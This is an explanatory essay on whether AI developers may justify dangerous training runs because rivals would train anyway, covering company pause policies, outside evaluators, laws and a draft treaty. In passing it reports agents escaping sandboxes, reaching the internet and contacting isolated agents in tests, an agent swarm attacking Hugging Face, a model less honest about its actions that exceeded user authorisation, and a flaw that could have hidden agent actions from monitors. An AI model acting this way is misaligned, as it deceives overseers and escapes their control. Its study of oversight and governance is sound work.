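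The main disagreement in the debate over Samin's criticism was whether it matters that someone else would train the model anyway. One side held that building a doomsday machine is forbidden as murder is, and that even if several other people plan to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. The other side's participant compared the developer to a surgeon operating on a dying patient, as Bostrom does, and met the same objection about consent. He argued for an exception to the usual prohibition when a terrible outcome may happen anyway and you can make it less likely, even after allowing for your own biases. For example, he thinks nuclear weapons are terrible, but he doesn't want a country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He agreed, however, that a developer would be highly reckless if she were the only one who could cause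 extinction, because she could then remove the danger by stopping.

Neither comparison is quite right. Bob's would-be murderer wants him dead, and another attempt on his life normally makes him less safe. The surgeon's treatment replaces the course of the illness, whereas a developer who joins the race leaves all her rivals in it. The developer is more like a tired bus driver who sees a drunk colleague about to set off. She is permitted to take the wheel from him, even if there is no time to ask the passengers. But his being drunk wouldn't excuse her driving if she could simply take away his keys, and it gives her no reason to start a second bus and race him down the mountain.

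Most philosophers who believe in a constraint against killing think it forbids you to kill one person to stop someone else from killing two others. The person you kill in that case is not among those you save, whereas with a risk of extinction, the same people face your risk and your rivals'. If a fifth company lowers everyone's chance of being killed from 20 to 18 percent by joining, its decision to join gives nobody worse prospects. The constraint is therefore weaker here than in ordinary cases. But people can still object that five companies are endangering them, and that the newest one relied on its own estimate to decide that its joining was good for them.

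### Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the dangers of AI for years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models and the written principles meant to guide them. When he moved, he wrote that companies like Anthropic are building technology with a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He added that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive.

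He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building a superintelligence safely. He has spent most of a year working on it, and the best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. Even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years. The only viable justification left, he thinks, is that someone else would build it. He says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to try.

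He joined Anthropic because he thought working there might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thinks the company probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of worrying behaviour, set an example to the industry and argue for regulation. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic when he imagines one, but he concedes that this comparison can mislead, because in that world the race might be slower and Anthropic's staff would be doing other things. His decision to join didn't depend on the company doing more good than harm, and he thinks his own work there could be right even if it does more harm overall. He doesn't think Anthropic must shut down alone, since some rivals intend to continue whatever anyone else does. He believes a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he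 wishes he were more confident that it would.

Critics asked Carlsmith what would have to happen before Anthropic should drop out, which he had not specified. They also objected to his plan to accept shares in the company, because someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. Carlsmith agrees that this is a conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate some of the money and partly for his own security and his family. He would give them up later if he comes to think he should.

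Carlsmith's position is more consistent than it first looks. A soldier can want every country to disarm and still serve in the army until they do. But Carlsmith was hired to shape how a model behaves, so his reasons justify taking his own job better than they justify deciding to start the next training run. They also rest on a judgement about what rivals would do, which becomes harder to revise once your income and relationships with colleagues depend on it.

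### Rules for people in a race

William Saunders resigned after three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, partly because he no longer trusted how the company's leaders made decisions. He had been thinking about the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project to build the bomb before Hitler did. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left once it was clear that Germany would not succeed, but nearly all the others stayed. Saunders concluded that people in a race are poor judges of whether they should be in it, and that they need rules to limit the damage if they are wrong.

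He has two rules for any decision that might lead to disaster. Those in charge should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least include people with no money or power at stake. They should also not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of a net benefit. He says benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, though ten times might be. In the example of the five companies, the careful developer removes 4 percentage points of her rivals' risk and adds 2 of her own, a ratio of two to one. She would fail his test even if joining didn't speed up the race.

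Four more rules apply to anyone who justifies a harmful step by saying that it's better for her to win than for a rival:

- Write down in advance what would make you stop, and have a workable plan for stopping.
- Find out how close the rival really is, so that you don't "race your own shadow".
- Weigh how bad the rival's victory would be against the danger of racing.
- Seriously try the alternatives, including negotiation, even if they will probably fail.

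His last two rules are not to give power to people whom nobody can hold accountable, and to notice when you can no longer keep to your own principles. He thinks the safest response at that point is usually to leave. He accepts that an AI company won't send everyone home, but suggests it could stop making models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable. At OpenAI he saw no serious effort to follow the rules about racing, apart from one failed attempt at an alternative.

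The rule about stopping is the hardest to keep. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, has said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it was unclear whether the AI was dangerous, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might lead to regulation or people might laugh and keep racing. He doesn't think he can name a test result in advance that would settle the question. That is an honest answer, and many political decisions are made this way, but it means deciding under the same pressure that Saunders wanted to guard against.

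### The most optimistic developer decides

When several people can each take a risk on behalf of everyone, careful individual judgement isn't enough. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a training run is too dangerous to start, and ten developers each study the question honestly. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the run safe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them starts it is

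1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

The person who acts is the one who most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the object's value.

The race argument makes the curse worse. A developer who correctly judges the run dangerous can calculate a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will start it. If she also believes she is safer than they are, she may decide to start first. The run could then go ahead even though all ten developers think it is too dangerous.

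Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position shouldn't act on their judgement alone. They can share their evidence, discount their own optimism, or let the group decide. If at least six of the ten had to approve the run, the chance of starting it by mistake would drop from 65 percent to about one in 6,800. Requiring all ten to agree would be safer still, but then a single developer could block a safe run by mistake. If each developer had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking a safe run dangerous, there would be a 65 percent chance that somebody blocked it.

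Real developers' errors are not independent, since they use similar methods and all profit from optimism. If they all make the same mistake, voting won't correct it. A vote among developers would reduce the unilateralist's curse, but it would give nobody else at risk a say.

### Seeking agreement instead

If a developer's best excuse for a dangerous run is that others would go ahead, it has a strong reason to try to get everyone to stop. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) takes a step in this direction. He had come to believe that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

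He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wanted limited exemptions from competition law so companies could cooperate on safety, and that he warned an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement.

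Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them. But if time is now so valuable, any acceleration Anthropic causes is more harmful, and the break-even points in the example become shorter.

Karpf objects that the plan leaves the industry to regulate itself. He says banks have supervisors on their premises because the law requires it and because the government can impose heavy fines. He also says evaluators who sit among far better-paid Anthropic staff and do similar work would eventually apply for jobs there. He is right that a company can withdraw what it has volunteered. But Amodei's essay calls on governments to make evaluators compulsory, so Karpf's objection is stronger against the voluntary step than against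 the whole plan.

The parties to an agreement must also be able to check that the others are complying. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. The article also describes a model of a two-player race, in which both sides may prefer to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the other side sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the side that is behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence of the danger may do more good than export controls.

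Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. A pause that China joined and others could verify would answer the worry about authoritarian states. Anyone who still opposed it would have to defend the training run on its benefits and their confidence that AI can be built safely, without appealing to what rivals might do.

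Critics disagree about what a company should do before any agreement exists. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then go as slowly as it can without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown alone can't be enough.

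Häggström (2026) goes further in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, holding that anyone on track to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever rivals do. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a policy that the writer Scott Alexander has argued against. If Häggström is right that Anthropic's plan will probably kill everyone, it is hard to see what could justify continuing. But if stopping would delay a disaster by some months and also make it more likely, as in the example where the careful developer's departure raises the risk from 18 to 20 percent, a duty to delay doesn't settle what she should do. She would need to know whether her departure would persuade anyone else to stop. If it persuaded one of her four rivals, the other three would still be as dangerous as before, so her departure would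 reduce the risk only if the race then lasted long enough for safety research to make up the difference.

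## What conditions do developers and governments now set for training runs?

Until rivals agree to stop, a training run is limited only by the rules its developer has adopted and by law. The moral arguments support four conditions: evidence before the run that it is safe enough, a judgement by people who don't profit from it, a say for those it would endanger, and a reliable way to stop it. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made some progress on evidence, outside judgement and stopping, but had given the people at risk no say. The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois gave nobody the power to forbid a run in advance.

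### What OpenAI wants to see before a run

A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the idea earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes an AI system's safety harder to establish than an aircraft's.

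*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training runs. The training team must document how it has repaired tasks on which the model could cheat, and whether the model recognises when it is being tested. The team must also show that it has hardened the sandboxes, had AI agents attack them, and stored tamper-proof records of what the agents did. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

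Someone outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the team has to answer. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If anyone later finds a flaw that undermines the safety case, OpenAI is supposed to pause every run that depends on that case. After a serious incident, OpenAI should notify affected third parties and publish what it learned.

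The vetoes are a sensible protection against one optimistic executive. But the three reviewers work for the same company, read the same document and want the same product to succeed, so they may well all make the same mistake.

The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that the full list would be "miles ahead" of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That seems right, since a blocked attempt reveals as much about the model as a successful one.

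OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company trains frontier models with no live internet access. Its internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review and oversee these decisions, so the board committee might not see some of them. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

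### What ended OpenAI's pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted smaller runs to provide "more evidence of alignment" before it went ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company lifted the hold on 28 August.

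Under the August changes, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary was a false alarm. A month later, they took about two and a half hours to halt the run in which an agent had reached the internet, so the company appears to have missed its own standard. The automatic pause in the September guidelines might not have helped, because it is meant for alerts that nobody acknowledges, and a reviewer had acknowledged this one.

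During the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Harder routes may still exist, and a more capable model might be able to exploit them easily.

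Outsiders couldn't check the conclusion either. Three weeks passed before OpenAI announced, on 23 October, that training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

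These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and a company that cared only about winning would have skipped them. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what evidence would be enough to resume, and when to tell anyone. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and had gone beyond what users authorised. Cancelling a release doesn't mean that training stops, since Mowshowitz cites a newspaper report that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning.

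### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy for models with dangerous capabilities, to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which has been in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that when a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace of development. It now publishes plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

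Anthropic's old promise depended only on whether its safeguards were good enough. The new version also depends on how close its rivals are, and Amodei says American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic will seldom have to pause. The change fits the argument that someone else would train the model anyway, and it has the same weakness, because every company in a close race can use the same reasoning at once.

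Anthropic has nevertheless paused some of its work since then. It suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 November it delayed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

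Anthropic's delay comes closer than OpenAI's pause to satisfying the moral arguments, because Anthropic stopped before the run instead of after an accident. Investors didn't punish the company, whose shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price movement can have many causes, though. But a six-week delay isn't a test of safety, and Anthropic hasn't named a result that would make it cancel the run.

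Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be done safely, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. The promise is of little use unless Anthropic has some way to tell that it can't build AI safely.

### Reviewers who can look but not forbid

Outside reviewers can check a developer's judgement about whether its models have crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. METR had already examined Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's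 Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which would mean the company was slow to recognise the warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers, which is a legitimate worry. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence, which is far better than if it had published nothing.

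OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

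Even with full access, these assessors wouldn't have the veto that a medical review board has. Apollo and METR can publish a damning report, but the company decides what to do about it.

### Laws that mostly begin at release

The EU's AI Act applies to some developers before they finish training. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a training run passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for risk assessment during development. But the Act largely exempts research and development on a model that isn't yet on the market. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn, but it can't forbid the training run.

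Companies can interpret their duties in much the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, applies the required risk procedures to externally deployed models, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so much of the danger can arise before these procedures fully apply.

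California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. People can hold a company to any promises about training in its published framework, but no official in these states has to approve a run or has the power to forbid one in advance. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy Californian law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. Enforcing the legal framework won't achieve much if it becomes a formality.

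In September, Florida's attorney general instead asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards, arguing that OpenAI itself admits its technology could threaten human survival. Some commentators doubted that the request was compatible with constitutional free speech protections. OpenAI replied that it was open to industry-wide state policies. A court order could in principle stop training, but plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge in each case, and such a case can easily fail before anyone examines the danger, as the collider lawsuits did.

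The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, covers training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

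However, nobody can enforce the accord. Companies also don't have to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard found that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor. An earlier order, from June, lets the government examine frontier models before their public release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that this scheme is voluntary too. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that officials won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work, but at present officials would have to rely on the companies' cooperation or on general laws such as product liability.

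### Who might get the power to say no

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act is stronger because government evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally. Under the same bill, a federal agency could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop frontier models. Since computing power is one of the main inputs, the agency could presumably cap the size of a training run. The bill would allow emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.

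Amodei has asked for similar powers, which would bind his own company. He wants the law to require a risk assessment before each frontier training run, and to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how lawmakers would define the self-improvement they want to restrict. An engineer who uses an AI agent to tidy training code is already using one model to improve the next. A rule based on the size of a run would be easier to enforce than one based on self-improvement, but size is a cruder measure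 of danger.

OpenAI's leaders also say the decision belongs to the public. In one post, the company wrote that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and said society should set them. They argued that people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if it did things far beyond their understanding. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, a measure its chief scientist admits is hard to compare between laboratories.

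Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which four in five American voters wanted safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Proposals the new Congress may consider range from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Even if one passed, it would give only Americans a say.

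### A treaty to exclude dangerous runs

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban on such runs is a draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and any later stage of training above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The ban would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

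Governments would verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so someone with 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But if better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then three years from now the same chips could achieve the same result in about seven months. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and lets its technical body lower the limits.

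The ban on research is the hardest part to defend, because inspectors can't observe ideas the way they can count chips. It would restrict what scientists may study, and governments could abuse the surveillance needed to enforce it, as Scher and colleagues admit. They also concede that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist. Mirror-life researchers proposed giving up much less, since they could forgo making whole mirror cells and keep nearly all the useful chemistry. A cap on training would still allow many specialised scientific models, but nobody knows how many cures would depend on a model above the cap.

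Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are wary of broad restrictions because they fear that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies, and that badly designed rules could put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. They would rather define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety. They also recommend starting now to develop ways to verify agreements, which would also be useful to supporters of a treaty. Incentives are a reasonable response to a risk that companies can reduce gradually, but they seem too weak for a run that might kill everyone, because a company could decide that winning the race was worth more than the reward for holding back.

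In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says that slowing down in America wouldn't stop its adversaries from advancing. This is a good objection to a ban that only America adopts, but it doesn't defeat a treaty that includes China unless cheating would be easy to hide. The draft relies on the difficulty of hiding the thousands of chips that a frontier run needs. The treaty would become harder to enforce as better methods reduced that number. Another drawback of delay is that a freeze agreed now would leave more capable models in use than one agreed when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft.

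The table below applies the moral conditions only to training runs, so a power to block a model's release doesn't count. Laws passed by elected legislatures get partial credit because they give some of the people exposed to the risk a say in the rules. The state laws get partial credit for independent judgement because of the audits planned in Illinois. The last column describes how the draft agreement would work if governments adopted and could enforce it.

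| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU AI Act | State laws | White House accord | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety before the run | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Independent judgement | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| A say for those exposed | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
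| Ability to stop a run | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Outside power to forbid a run in advance | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
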